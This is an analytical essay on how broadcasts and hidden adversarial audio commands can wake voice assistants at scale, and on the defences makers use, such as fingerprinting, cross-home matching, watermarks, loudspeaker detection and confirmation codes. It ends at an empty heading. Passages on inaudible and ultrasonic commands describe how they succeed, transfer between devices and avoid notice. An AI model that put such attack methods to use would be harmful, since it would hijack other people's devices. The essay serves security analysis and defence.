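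Researchers have also tested commands pitched near the upper limit of human hearing. According to The Debrief's *Ultrasonic Acoustic Attack*, the four best-known assistants of the time, Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana and Alexa, were all vulnerable to some degree. In one version, a single device both played the command and responded to it. This worked silently from start to finish only with Siri on three older iPhone models. On two MacBooks, the assistant still replied aloud, which might alert the owner. A broadcast attack would also require the transmission and the television's loudspeakers to reproduce such high pitches.

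### From one room to many

Loudspeakers, rooms and microphones all change the sound that passes through them. Hard walls return echoes, soft furniture absorbs some of the sound, and moving a device by a metre changes the mixture that reaches it. Speech recognisers can understand a person despite most of these changes because they are trained on speech recorded in many places. But a hidden command depends on finer details of the sound, which the same changes can destroy.

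In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), attacks did much worse in a real office than in simulation, and none produced the exact phrase the researchers wanted in the main office test. A later version, adapted to rooms more like the office, succeeded in 8.4 per cent of attempts. Two of the 50 recordings worked every time, and they accounted for nearly half of those successes if each recording was tried equally often. Most of the others were useless. An attacker could discard the failures and broadcast a reliable recording, although success in one office would not show that it would work elsewhere.

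Other experiments have had more success in different rooms. *Imperio* (2019) tested its attacks in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, with and without a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone. The researchers were surprised to get the best results in the lecture room, which had the strongest reverberation. Three university rooms are a small sample of the places where people keep smart speakers, but the result shows that an echoing room does not necessarily protect a device.

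In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) used simulation on a much larger scale, running more than eight million evaluations on the speech recognisers Whisper and wav2vec. They also ran real-world tests. They argue that earlier work left out the effects of a room's geometry and oversimplified whether people would detect an attack, and that this has weakened researchers' understanding of the risk.

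Their main result is that taking acoustics into account raised the recognisers' word error rate by up to 94.5 per cent in relative terms. For example, if an attack that ignored acoustics made a recogniser get 40 per cent of words wrong, an increase of that size would make it get about 78 per cent wrong. Earlier experiments may therefore have underestimated attacks as well as overestimated them, since a test may have failed only because the researchers had not allowed for the room's acoustics.

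Cullen and colleagues also distinguish how noticeable an attack is at its source from how strongly it affects the device. Earlier studies often used one measure for both, but the two can differ in a home. Someone beside the television hears the programme clearly, while a smart speaker in the next room receives a quieter, more echoing version. A change strong enough to work on the distant device may be obvious to the person beside the television. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, another study from 2026, likewise notes that people can typically hear attacks that work over the air.

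The eight million evaluations in *Room for Error* tested two recognisers and no wake-word detectors, and their number is not a count of homes. A higher error rate means that the transcript was wrong, not that it contained a chosen command. A simulation also captures only the acoustics that its designers put into it, and the 2023 office test shows the risk of relying on simulation alone. *Room for Error* does show that the room can change a study's conclusions. A success rate from one meeting room is therefore a poor estimate of the rate across a city, and it could be too high or too low.

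### From a laboratory success to a fleet

To affect a fleet, a hidden command has to pass several stages in each home. If a programme plays within earshot of $N$ devices that run the same assistant, the expected number that complete the action is

$$N \times p_{\text{wake}} \times p_{\text{command}} \times p_{\text{action}}$$

Here $p_{\text{wake}}$ is the share of devices that wake, $p_{\text{command}}$ is the share of those that understand the command, and $p_{\text{action}}$ is the share of those that carry it out without being stopped by a confirmation request, a code or a missing account.

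If a million devices were within earshot, 1 per cent woke, 60 per cent of those understood the command and half of those completed it, the broadcast would operate 3,000 devices. These figures are invented to show which measurements matter. Raising the share that understand the command to 96 per cent would increase the total to 4,800, while lowering the share that wake to one in ten thousand would reduce it to 30. CommanderSong and most of the later studies measured something like $p_{\text{command}}$, in one place and without the other stages. The share of devices in ordinary homes that a hidden wake word would activate is unknown, and it could change the total a hundredfold.

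That share is likely to be low. The recording would often have to fool two wake-word detectors, and a change that works on one may not work on the other. It would have to do this on hardware of different ages and in rooms the attacker has never seen. A software update could also make the recording useless before it aired.

However, an attacker with a large enough audience does not need a high success rate. Devices in one fleet also run the same or similar software, so poor transfer between different recognisers is less of an obstacle. Anyone can buy a speaker and test recordings on it, and the garbled phrases of 2016 worked on Google's recogniser without inside knowledge of it.

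It is also unclear how much an attacker would gain by hiding the command. Burger King triggered speakers around the country with an ordinary sentence spoken by an actor. Hiding a command would mainly delay its discovery, which would matter little for a single prank but would help a lot if an advertiser or criminal wanted to repeat the command for weeks.

None of these studies reports a broadcast in which a hidden command controlled a deployed fleet of voice assistants. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an entry in its collection of AI incidents and hazards, describes a demonstration by researchers, apparently AudioHijack, though it could be misread as reporting such a broadcast. According to its AI-generated summary, altered podcasts, videos or music can hijack "AI voice assistants and smart speakers", but Chen and colleagues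 left tests on smart speakers to future work.

No attack using hidden commands has been documented, but one could more easily go unnoticed than an attack using audible triggers, because owners would have little reason to connect a device's odd behaviour with a broadcast. The device's maker would be more likely to detect it by comparing requests across homes.

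## How assistants recognise and ignore broadcast sound

Amazon has been comparing requests across homes since at least February 2018. When the same recording of "Alexa" reaches its servers from several customers at about the same time, the servers treat it as a broadcast and ignore it. Amazon also makes acoustic fingerprints of advertisements before they air, so most Echos can recognise them without contacting a server. Other defences detect a hidden mark in the sound or signs that it came from a loudspeaker. If these defences fail, the assistant may still refuse a request in an unfamiliar voice or ask for confirmation.

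Some of these measures stop a device from waking, while others stop only the action that would have followed. The second kind protects privacy less, because the device may send some of the household's conversation to the servers before a check there cancels an order.

### Turning a recording into bits

Amazon explained the fingerprinting method on its research site in January 2019, shortly before a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Forest Whitaker asks an Alexa-enabled toothbrush to play his podcast. According to Amazon Science's *Why Alexa won't wake up when she hears her name*, the software divides the sound into short, overlapping time windows and measures the energy in a series of frequency bands in each window, on a logarithmic scale. This produces a grid of time against frequency. For each block of two by two cells, the software adds and subtracts the four values in a fixed way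 and records one bit, which shows whether the result is positive or negative. Together, the bits form the fingerprint.

The post does not print the formula, but it cites a 2002 method from Philips Research as a model. Haitsma and Kalker, in *A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System*, set the bit for time window $n$ and frequency band $m$ to 1 if

$$[E(n,m) - E(n,m+1)] - [E(n-1,m) - E(n-1,m+1)] > 0$$

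and to 0 otherwise, where $E$ is the energy in a cell. The bit records whether the difference between two neighbouring bands has grown or shrunk since the previous window. Here is one block with invented values:

| | Band $m$ | Band $m+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier window | 6 | 4 |
| Later window | 9 | 5 |

The difference between the bands grows from 2 to 4, so the result is 4 − 2 = 2 and the bit is 1. On a logarithmic scale, turning up the television adds the same amount to all four cells, which leaves the result at 2. A tinny loudspeaker that weakens band $m$ subtracts the same amount from both cells in that column, which also leaves it at 2. The bit can therefore stay the same despite many of the changes that a television and a room make to a recording. Noise is harder to handle because it changes the cells unequally.

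The software compares two recordings by counting the bits that differ between their fingerprints. Suppose Amazon has stored a 64-bit fingerprint of an advertisement, and an Echo picks up the advertisement while a dishwasher is running. The table shows the two fingerprints in groups of eight bits, again with invented values.

| Stored advertisement | Sound at the Echo | Differing bits |
|---|---|---|
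| 10110010 | 10110110 | 1 |
| 01101100 | 01001101 | 2 |
| 11100001 | 11000001 | 1 |
| 00011011 | 10011001 | 2 |
| 10010110 | 10010010 | 1 |
| 01110100 | 00110111 | 3 |
| 11001010 | 11001010 | 0 |
| 00101101 | 01101001 | 2 |

Twelve of the 64 bits differ, so the bit error rate is 18.75 per cent. Two unrelated recordings would differ in about half their bits, like two series of coin tosses. According to Amazon, the same is true of two separate utterances of "Alexa". A fingerprint can therefore block an actor's line without blocking a viewer who repeats it word for word.

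### How much sound a match needs

Unrelated recordings can look alike by chance, especially if their fingerprints are short. If all the bits were independent, the bit error rate between unrelated fingerprints of $n$ bits would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

The standard deviation is 6.25 percentage points for 64 bits and about 1.6 for 1,024. The more standard deviations a bit error rate is below 50 per cent, the less likely it is to have arisen by chance.

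Noise raises the bit error rate of a true match towards 50 per cent. Doets and Lagendijk, of Delft University of Technology, found that this rate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio. By that rule, four times as much noise would double the rate in the example from 18.75 to 37.5 per cent, although the rule must break down as the rate nears 50 per cent.

| Fingerprint length | Standard deviation | Clear match (18.75%) | Noisy match (37.5%) |
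|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 6.25 points | 5 deviations below 50% | 2 deviations below |
| 256 bits | 3.1 points | 10 deviations below | 4 deviations below |
| 1,024 bits | 1.6 points | 20 deviations below | 8 deviations below |

With a 64-bit fingerprint, about 3 per cent of unrelated recordings would look at least as similar as the noisy match, and a system that accepted such matches would ignore many genuine requests. With 1,024 bits, unrelated recordings would almost never look that similar. Amazon's servers therefore keep comparing the fingerprint of an incoming request as it grows. They require more bits from noisy audio than from clean audio before accepting a match.

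A large library also needs longer fingerprints. In the example, an unrelated recording would differ from a stored fingerprint in 12 bits or fewer about once in 4.4 million comparisons. But if the servers compared each request with 10,000 fingerprints of that length, about one genuine request in 440 would match one by accident.

Real fingerprints need to be longer still, because neighbouring bits are not independent: sound changes gradually, and the time windows overlap. Haitsma and Kalker compared 100,000 random pairs of fingerprints from a database of 10,000 songs. Each fingerprint had 8,192 bits and covered about three seconds. Independent bits would have given a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points, but Haitsma and Kalker measured 1.48 points. By the formula above, their 8,192 bits provided about as much evidence as 1,140 independent ones.

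They accepted a match if fewer than 35 per cent of the bits differed, and calculated that a match would occur by chance about 3.6 times in 10²⁰ comparisons. They then distorted excerpts from four pieces of music, including "O Fortuna" and an AC/DC song. Ordinary MP3 compression changed about 8 per cent of the bits and a poor mobile-phone connection changed 25 to 32 per cent, so both still produced matches. Among the distortions they tried, only large changes in playback speed exceeded the limit. None of these tests used a television and a microphone in a furnished room, and Amazon's post gives no bit error rates from homes.

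### Checks on the device and on the servers

Most Echos compare the sound with a small set of stored fingerprints each time they detect "Alexa". The set generally covers only commercials that Amazon expects to be on air, because the device has limited processing power. If the device finds a match, it doesn't wake, and the audio stays in the home.

Amazon's servers check every request that starts with a wake word against a much larger library of commercials and other media. They can also use the words that follow the wake word, so they have more sound to compare. Searching a large library can be fast. Haitsma and Kalker estimated that a PC of the time would need about 20 minutes to compare one clip with every position in 10,000 songs, but checking only the likely positions cut the average search to 1.5 milliseconds.

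The library can't cover a live joke or an unannounced advertisement, so the servers compare each request with a fraction of the others arriving at about the same time. If the audio matches requests from at least two other customers, Amazon calls it a media event and ignores the request. The servers also average the matching fingerprints and keep the result in a small cache, so they can recognise the broadcast if somebody plays a recording of it later.

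The servers check for a match after the device has woken. In 2019, a *Popular Science* reporter replayed a joke in which the talk-show host Stephen Colbert had told Alexa on air to buy 20 bundles of paper towels. An Echo Dot woke briefly and then turned off, according to the magazine's article *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking*. The test involved one device and a replay, so it doesn't show how many Echos responded when the joke first aired.

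The comparison between customers should work best for large audiences. Amazon does not say what share of other requests its servers compare each one with, so the 1 per cent used here is only an illustration. If a broadcast wakes 10,000 Echos, each request will be compared with about 100 others containing the same audio, far more than the two needed. If a local radio programme wakes 50, the average is 0.5, and about nine requests in ten will be compared with fewer than two. Small broadcasts would mostly go undetected, although they also reach fewer homes.

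Detection also depends on timing. A podcast with a hidden command might reach thousands of people over several weeks without three of their requests ever arriving together. The cache would not help, because it holds only recordings that the servers have already recognised.

Alexa could also ignore genuine requests by mistake. During a Super Bowl, many people speak to Alexa over the same commentary. If the commentary is much louder than their voices, the fingerprints could match even though the requests differ. Amazon does not say how often this happens.

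Amazon's engineers had thought of most of these checks before the Echo went on sale. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe (2017), in *Audible command filtering*, a patent that Amazon applied for in September 2014, describe stored fingerprints, comparisons between devices, and an instruction that cancels a command on many devices at once. They were concerned that so many activations would annoy viewers and might overwhelm a central server. The patent also covers checking a request against an advertisement's scheduled airtime. Used alone, that check would block anyone who happened to speak to Alexa at that moment. The patent does not show which of these methods Amazon put into use, but Amazon confirmed in its 2019 post that it had adopted the fingerprints and the comparisons.

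### How many devices stay silent

Amazon has given one figure for the share of devices that ignore broadcasts the company does not know about in advance. In a blog post of 2 February 2018, quoted in Language Log's *Alexa disguises her name?*, it said that the method "isn't perfect" but that "as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices won't respond". The more technical 2019 post gives no success rate.

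"As many as" suggests the best results rather than the average, but some news coverage dropped this qualification. Stone (2018), for example, reported in *Why Your Echo Won't Perk Up During Amazon's Super Bowl Ad* that Amazon could prevent 80 to 90 per cent of devices from responding.

It is also unclear which devices Amazon counted. In the earlier illustration, an advertisement reached a million speakers and woke 10,000. If Amazon meant 80 to 90 per cent of the devices that woke, 1,000 to 2,000 would still respond. If it meant 80 to 90 per cent of all devices within earshot, the figure would be little evidence that the defence works, because 99 per cent would have stayed silent without any defence. The first meaning is more likely, since Amazon was describing what happens once devices start waking.

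Language Log's author doubted that the servers could work fast enough. He suggested that Amazon might instead monitor broadcasts and look for the cause whenever activations suddenly rose. The 2019 post shows that the servers do compare requests with each other, and they have more time than he seemed to think. A spoken command lasts a few seconds, and the servers can cancel it any time before the assistant acts. Streamed television often runs behind cable or satellite, so the servers can also use requests from the first homes to recognise and cancel later ones. The first few requests have no earlier ones to match, which probably explains some of the remaining 10 to 20 per cent.

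### What Amazon asks of advertisers

Fingerprinting an advertisement in advance avoids this delay, but only if Amazon receives the recording in time. Amazon's current rules ask for the final audio or video at least 12 business days before a television advertisement first airs, and at least 4 business days before release in most other media. Advertisers must also provide the schedule and expected audience size, which Amazon can use to decide which fingerprints to store on the devices and when.

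The rules also require distinctive sound in the three seconds before and after "Alexa", at about the same volume as the word, so an advertisement's script cannot open with "Alexa". The wake word alone is too short to provide many bits. In a silent passage, background noise such as a dishwasher or traffic would determine the bits, which would then differ from home to home.

Amazon also advises advertisers not to use the wake word at all in advertisements that play on an Echo itself, for example between songs, because it has no reliable way to keep the device from waking itself. If the advertiser insists, Amazon will take extra steps but does not guarantee that they will work. The patent *Detecting self-generated wake expressions* addresses this problem, but Amazon still advises advertisers to write "just ask" or "tell your device" instead of the wake word.

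These rules depend on cooperation. A company that wants to trigger other people's speakers, as Burger King did, will not send Amazon its commercial two weeks early, and a live news programme has no recording to send, so Amazon has to rely on the comparison between customers. The cat-food advertisement that started an order in Britain was Amazon's own, so even cooperation does not guarantee success.

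### Marks hidden in the sound

An audio watermark is a pattern added to a recording that machines can detect but people do not hear. An advertiser could use one to mark a commercial that assistants should ignore, so the assistants would not need stored copies of commercials for comparison.

Amazon may have used something similar in its early commercials. It said it altered their sound, but a spokeswoman quoted by Stone would not explain how. A Reddit user had found that some of the commercials were unusually quiet in one band of high frequencies. He recorded someone saying "Alexa", weakened the same band, and found that his Echo no longer woke. The quiet band could have been a signal to the Echo, or it could have made the word too unlike the detector's pattern to be recognised. Language Log found no such gap in the ten uses of "Alexa" in Amazon's 2018 Super Bowl commercial, so Amazon had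 probably switched to another method by then.

In 2019 Amazon presented a true watermark for sound that travels through a room. Echoes distort a watermark on its way to the microphone, and the detector has no exact record of when the sound left the loudspeaker, so it is hard to compare the received sound with a clean copy of the watermark. According to Amazon Science's *Audio watermarking algorithm is first to solve "second-screen problem" in real time*, the researchers repeated a short noise pattern several times and compared the repetitions with each other, because the room distorts them all in much the same way.

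Music also repeats, so a steady drumbeat could look like a watermark. The researchers therefore turned some pieces of the pattern upside down, following a key that the detector also has. In simplified form, if the room changes the pattern $w$ into $w'$, piece $k$ arrives as $s_k w'$, where the key sets $s_k$ to +1 or −1. The detector multiplies each piece by $s_k$ again. Because $s_k^2 = 1$, every piece becomes $w'$, and the pieces match. A drumbeat $d$ was never inverted, so the same step turns it into $s_k d$. Some of its repetitions are now upside down, and they no longer match the others.

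With about two seconds of watermarked sound, the detector was almost perfectly accurate even when the microphone was more than 20 feet (6 metres) from the loudspeaker. *Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation* (2019) describes the system as robust to reverberation and ordinary audio processing. The detector needs the same amount of computation however many advertisements carry the watermark, whereas fingerprinting needs more as its library grows. That makes the detector attractive for small devices such as wireless headsets.

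Amazon said, however, that recognising "Alexa" in media posed further problems that its engineers were still working on. It did not name them, but one is probably that the word takes much less than two seconds to say. A watermark also works only if the broadcaster agrees to add it. Like a fingerprint, it could make the device ignore a genuine request from a user talking over the commercial.

### What Google and Apple have disclosed

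Google and Apple have published much less about broadcasts, and in 2019 both declined to tell *Popular Science* how they handle them. Google's patents give some idea of what its engineers have considered. *Recorded media hotword trigger suppression* (Gruenstein, Schalkwyk and Sharifi, 2020) covers wake words in recorded media. *Hotword suppression* (Bacchiani, Gruenstein and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detects a watermark in the sound and stops the device from processing it. In a later Google patent with the same title, one device adds the watermark to whatever it plays, so that a second device nearby ignores any wake word in it. A phone playing a video could then stop a nearby speaker from responding, even if the video's maker had not added a watermark.

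None of these patents shows that Google's products work like this. The company's reported block on the Burger King commercial is better evidence that it can stop a particular recording from triggering its devices. Its June 2026 update to Gemini for Home was not specific to broadcasts. Apple does not appear to have published anything about comparing audio from different customers.

Amazon has also released few new details since 2025. Its FAQs explain how customers can review and delete their recordings and transcripts, which lets an owner check whether a broadcast reached the servers. In February 2026 it ran a Super Bowl commercial for Alexa+ with the actor Chris Hemsworth (Ads of the World, *Alexaaaa+*, 2026). Amazon does not appear to have said how many devices responded to it, or whether the figure of 80 to 90 per cent still holds for Alexa+.

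### Telling a loudspeaker from a person

A device that could recognise sound from a loudspeaker could ignore a broadcast without needing a copy of it, a watermark or requests from other homes. It could also reject hidden commands without detecting their content, because they too have to be played through a loudspeaker.

In 2018 Amazon reported a system that detects media sound in a room. It analyses the frequencies in the sound and the slight differences in when it reaches each of an Echo Dot's seven microphones. The timing indicates where the source is and whether it moves, and a moving source is more likely to be a person than a television. In tests described in Amazon Science's *How Alexa Is Learning to Ignore TV, Radio, and Other Media Players*, the system recognised every combination of sounds that included singing, and 97 per cent of cases in which speech was mixed with background music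 or effects.

For media speech on its own, accuracy was only 76 per cent, and 68 per cent without the timing information. The most important case here, an actor giving a command in a quiet scene, was among the hardest for the system. The system also detects only whether media sound is present, and a person may be speaking to Alexa while the television is on. An assistant that refused every request while a television was playing would be useless for much of the evening.

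Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, a study first presented in 2022, tried to identify the source of the command itself. Their system, ArrayID, uses the ring of microphones found in many smart speakers. A mouth and a loudspeaker spread sound differently, which leaves small differences between the microphones. ArrayID measures how much the logarithm of the sound level varies around the ring:

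$$A_F = \mathrm{std}(\log[y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_N])$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the sounds at the $N$ microphones, and std is the standard deviation. Moving the speaker to another part of the room changes the distance to every microphone, but the spread of those distances around a small ring of microphones stays nearly the same, so the measure depends mainly on the source. ArrayID combines it with other features of the sound and is trained on examples of live and replayed speech.

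The team collected 32,780 commands from 20 people and 14 playback devices. When ArrayID had learned from half the samples, it wrongly accepted 13 of 22,539 recordings and wrongly rejected 40 of 10,241 live commands. Accuracy depended heavily on the conditions:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People whose voices ArrayID had learned | 99.84% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Speaker walking around | 98.2% |
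| People whose voices it had not learned, on average | 92.97% |
| The worst result for one such person | 74.53% |
| Background noise of 45 decibels | 98.8% |
| Background noise of 65 decibels | 86.3% |

The best result required about 13 minutes of recordings from each person. With less than three minutes, accuracy was still 99.14 per cent. At the lowest rejection rate, a household that gave 20 commands a day would lose about one request every two weeks. If the 7 per cent error rate applied equally to live speech, a visitor would lose more than one a day.

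An actor in an advertisement is also unfamiliar to the system, so the result for unfamiliar people may be a better guide to broadcasts than the headline figure. Noise presents a similar problem, because a television loud enough to activate a speaker across the room often plays over conversation and kitchen appliances. ArrayID detected all 100 playings of an earlier hidden-command attack that the team re-created. But that attack wasn't designed to evade ArrayID, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect one that was.

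A check that rejects all sound from loudspeakers would also reject people who use one on purpose. A person who cannot speak may use a device that reads typed words aloud, and a voice assistant can be especially useful to them if they also have difficulty reaching a light switch. Makers would need to let such users turn the check off.

Checks that use several kinds of evidence also risk blocking genuine requests when they are set to stop more broadcasts. Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung built a system that records how users reacted to earlier mistakes. At its most cautious setting, it blocked none of 100 clear, genuine requests but stopped only 18 per cent of unintentional activations. It acts after the device has woken and transcribed the speech, so a user would see the light come on and then get no reply. It typically adds less than 60 milliseconds of delay.

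### Recognising the user

Unlike a phone, a kitchen speaker has to serve guests, so it cannot refuse every unfamiliar voice. One compromise is to let anyone play music but reserve some requests for voices the device recognises. SEO-Day's *Google patent* (2026) describes a recently granted patent for giving trusted users extra rights, such as control of thermostats, locks and lights. The patent does not show that Google's speakers already do this.

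Recognising the speaker could also help when a conversation continues without a wake word. The patent *Accepting voice commands based on user identity* describes a device that, while in conversation with one person, does not respond to another. It would ignore a television voice even if the words made sense as a reply. However, two people could not easily use it to plan a shopping list together.

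Voice recognition is a weaker defence against broadcasts because a large audience will include some people who sound like the speaker, even if the broadcaster imitates no one in particular. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an actor's voice has a 1 per cent chance of passing for a member of any given household. That is good protection for one home, but if the advertisement woke speakers in 10,000 homes, the actor would pass in about 100. Voice recognition reduces the number of devices that act, but it should not be the only barrier to opening a door.

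### Confirming consequential actions

A confirmation step gives the household a chance to stop an action even if every earlier check has failed, but it does not prevent the device from waking.

The protection depends on what the assistant accepts as confirmation. Background talk can supply a "yes", as it did in Portland, but a broadcast is much less likely to contain a household's own four-digit code. However, guests can overhear a code, and users have to say it every time. Requiring approval on a phone would stop both broadcasts and guests from confirming a request, but it would make a hands-free assistant much less useful to someone with wet hands or limited movement.

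Makers can limit this inconvenience by asking for confirmation only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. Amazon's optional code for purchases is one example. Unlocking a door or sending an email deserves at least as much care, because a mistaken order of cat food can be refunded but the maker cannot reverse either of these actions.

Few people would accept having to give a code for every timer, lamp or alarm. But an unwanted alarm, like the one *South Park* set for a viewer, is a nuisance even if it does no lasting harm, so for these small actions the assistant has to recognise the broadcast before it carries out the command. An assistant could also announce new alarms aloud, as many already do, so that anyone in the room could cancel them, though this would not help a person asleep upstairs while someone else had the television on.

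## Whether simultaneous triggering is a distinct systemic risk

Simultaneous triggering is a distinct systemic risk only if the timing increases the total harm. If an advertisement sets an unwanted alarm in 10,000 homes, the harm may amount to no more than 10,000 separate nuisances. One way to test this is to imagine the same false wakes, with the same result in each home, spread over a week instead of a few seconds. If the total harm would be the same, the broadcast is just a common cause of many small problems. The systemic part is any extra harm that occurs because the false wakes coincide.

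The total harm from mistaken cat food orders mostly grows in proportion to the number of orders, since each customer has one order to cancel regardless of how many others are affected. The harm from server load also depends on timing. A server that easily handles 10,000 extra requests over a week may fail if they all arrive at once, and then people who never heard the broadcast lose the service too.

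Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use "systemic risk" to mean, roughly, widespread instability that comes from correlated behaviour and impairs a system's normal functioning. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes systemic risk, which threatens the system as a whole, from systematic risk, which many parties share, so that adding more parties does not average it away. If a detector mistakes the same line for its wake word in every home, the error is systematic, but it becomes systemic only if the activations damage something the homes share.

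*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, lists three sources of accumulated losses: single points of failure, correlated triggers, and systemic risk such as unexpected interactions among many agents. Under this classification, a broadcast is a correlated trigger and the maker's servers are a single point of failure. Speakers in different homes rarely affect one another, so little about a broadcast would be systemic in this narrower sense. The broader sense suits the subject better, because an overloaded server can harm many people without a chain reaction between devices.

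### How correlation changes the number of devices

Suppose $N$ devices are within earshot of a broadcast and each wakes with probability $p$. The expected number that wake is $Np$. Any tendency of the devices to respond alike leaves this number unchanged but heavily affects the spread around it.

Ross and colleagues give the variance of an average of $N$ correlated quantities. It has one part that shrinks as $N$ grows and another that does not. Multiplying by $N^2$ turns the average into a total, and $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, so the number of devices that wake, $K$, has the variance

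$$\mathrm{Var}(K) = Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho]$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between two devices. It is 0 if one device's response gives no information about another's, and 1 if they always respond alike. The table applies the formula to one million devices, each with a 1 per cent chance of responding. All the figures are illustrative.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Mean number that wake | Standard deviation |
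|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 9,950 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,500 |

Even a correlation of 0.001, which a test on a few dozen speakers would never detect, makes the spread about thirty times wider. In the last row, the standard deviation is three times the mean, even though the number of devices cannot fall below zero. This can happen if, for example, about one broadcast in 11 wakes 109,000 devices and the rest wake none.

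Suppose the maker's servers can absorb 50,000 extra requests at once. If the devices triggered independently, a broadcast would practically never exceed that limit. In the correlated pattern, one broadcast in 11 would cause more than twice that many requests. The average is the same in both cases, so an engineer who planned only for the average would miss the difference.

The formula describes uncertainty about how many devices a broadcast will wake, before anyone knows how well the recording matches the detector. It does not measure harm, and it covers only part of the problem. If tests had already shown that a particular advertisement woke 1 per cent of devices, the total would be close to 10,000 at each airing, but the devices would still all wake at the same time.

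Nobody appears to have published a value of $\rho$ for a real fleet. $\rho$ is probably above zero, because in laboratory tests some recordings repeatedly woke the same speaker and others rarely did. But those tests used only a few speakers in a cabinet, so we cannot tell from them whether 0.1 is too high or too low.

### How many homes could respond

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-five per cent said they had a smart speaker, and the margin of error for the whole sample was 1.6 percentage points. The figure is a share of adults, although the trade site Radio Ink reported it as a share of homes under the headline *AI-Linked Smart Speakers Reach 35% of US Homes, Pew Finds*.

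The market research firm Parks Associates found that half of American internet households own a smart speaker or smart display, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026).

The two results are compatible. Parks included displays, while Pew asked about "a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo or Apple Homepod". Some owners of a device with a screen may not think of it as a speaker. Parks also left out homes without internet access, which raises the percentage. For example, if 90 per cent of homes had internet access (an invented figure), half of internet households would be 45 per cent of all households. Parks counted a household if anyone in it owned a device, whereas someone whose partner bought the speaker might tell Pew that they did not have one.

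Neither figure measures how many devices a broadcast could reach, which depends on how many speakers are near a television, how many are muted and which assistants they run. Purchases give some idea of which assistants are most common. Parks Associates' *New data highlights key metrics informing leading consumer electronics companies and platforms* reports that among households that had recently acquired a smart speaker, over half chose an Amazon device, 18 per cent a Google one and 8 per cent Apple's HomePod. Amazon also accounted for 78 per cent of recent smart display purchases. Recent purchases may not match the devices already in people's homes, but they suggest that Amazon has many more devices in use than Google or Apple.

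As a rough illustration, suppose an advertisement played in 10 million households with internet access, half of them had a smart speaker or display, and half of those used Alexa. The advertisement would reach 2.5 million homes with Alexa. If Alexa responded in one in a hundred of those homes, the advertisement would trigger it in 25,000.

### What an assistant could do after waking

The potential harm depends on what the assistant can control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* reports that, in the same survey, 18 per cent of adults had a doorbell that uses AI, 13 per cent a robot vacuum and 11 per cent a thermostat. A broadcast may not be able to operate any of these devices. Pew asked whether they had AI features, and a thermostat can learn when a household likes the heating on without a microphone.

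Voice commands usually reach such equipment through a linked assistant. According to Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home*, more than a third of households that use a control platform consider Alexa or Ring, Amazon's home security brand, their main one. But households often add separate apps as they buy more devices, so one assistant may control only some of the equipment. Parks also counts 26 million households with six or more smart home devices. A broadcast command would probably have its largest physical effects in those homes. In a home with one unlinked speaker, the only effect might be an unexpected answer.

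Amazon is also putting its newest assistant, Alexa+, into televisions. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon made the assistant free on compatible Fire TV devices in the United States on 19 August 2026 and began upgrading them automatically. Viewers can use it to dim lights, see a camera feed or control a paired lock. Customers have bought nearly 300 million Fire TV devices, but that total includes devices outside the United States and models that cannot run Alexa+. Many Fire TV devices also accept speech only while someone holds a button on the remote, so a broadcast alone cannot trigger them.

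| Product | What it can do | How speech reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Echo with Alexa+ | Shop, send email, control linked equipment | Wake word, from across a room |
| Fire TV with Alexa+ | Control linked lights, locks and cameras | Wake word on hands-free models; remote button on others |
| AI doorbell, vacuum or thermostat | Its own function | Usually through a linked assistant |
| Chatbot app | Answer questions, and act through any linked accounts | Usually after someone starts a voice conversation |

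About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Gottfried and colleagues, but someone usually has to open the app first, so counting every AI product as a potential target would greatly exaggerate exposure. Exposure could grow if more companies sell assistants that listen all day. Advanced Television's article cites Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is developing a portable, screenless companion, but the article does not say whether the device will use a wake word.

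### Shared servers

The 2014 patent application by Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe warned that a broadcast might overwhelm a central server, but gave no number of requests. Bloomberg's account, quoted by Language Log, added the phrase "millions of simultaneous requests".

Amazon was still working on the problem eight years later. Wightman, Narayanan and Rashid (2024), in *Post-speech recognition request surplus detection and prevention*, describe a way to tell when the number of artificial commands detected across many devices exceeds a set threshold. The title suggests that the check runs after speech recognition. If so, it might group requests by their words and catch copies whose sound had changed too much to match a fingerprint. The patent does not show that Amazon uses the method.

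Companies patent solutions to problems that may never occur, so the two patents are weak evidence that an overload is likely. They show that people with access to Amazon's systems considered one plausible. The only acknowledged overload, at Meta's conference, involved a development server that Meta had not set up for a crowd.

The harm from an overload would depend on how long it lasted. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service can process 20,000 requests a second and normally receives 15,000. A broadcast then adds 109,000 requests over five seconds. The total rises to 36,800 a second, and after five seconds about 84,000 requests are waiting. The service then has 5,000 requests a second to spare, so it clears the queue in about 17 seconds.

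A delay of that length would annoy people but do little lasting harm, except perhaps to someone using an assistant to call for help. The overload could last much longer if users repeated their requests, devices reconnected automatically or the servers crashed. The risk therefore depends on both how many devices wake and how the service handles excess demand.

### Shared models

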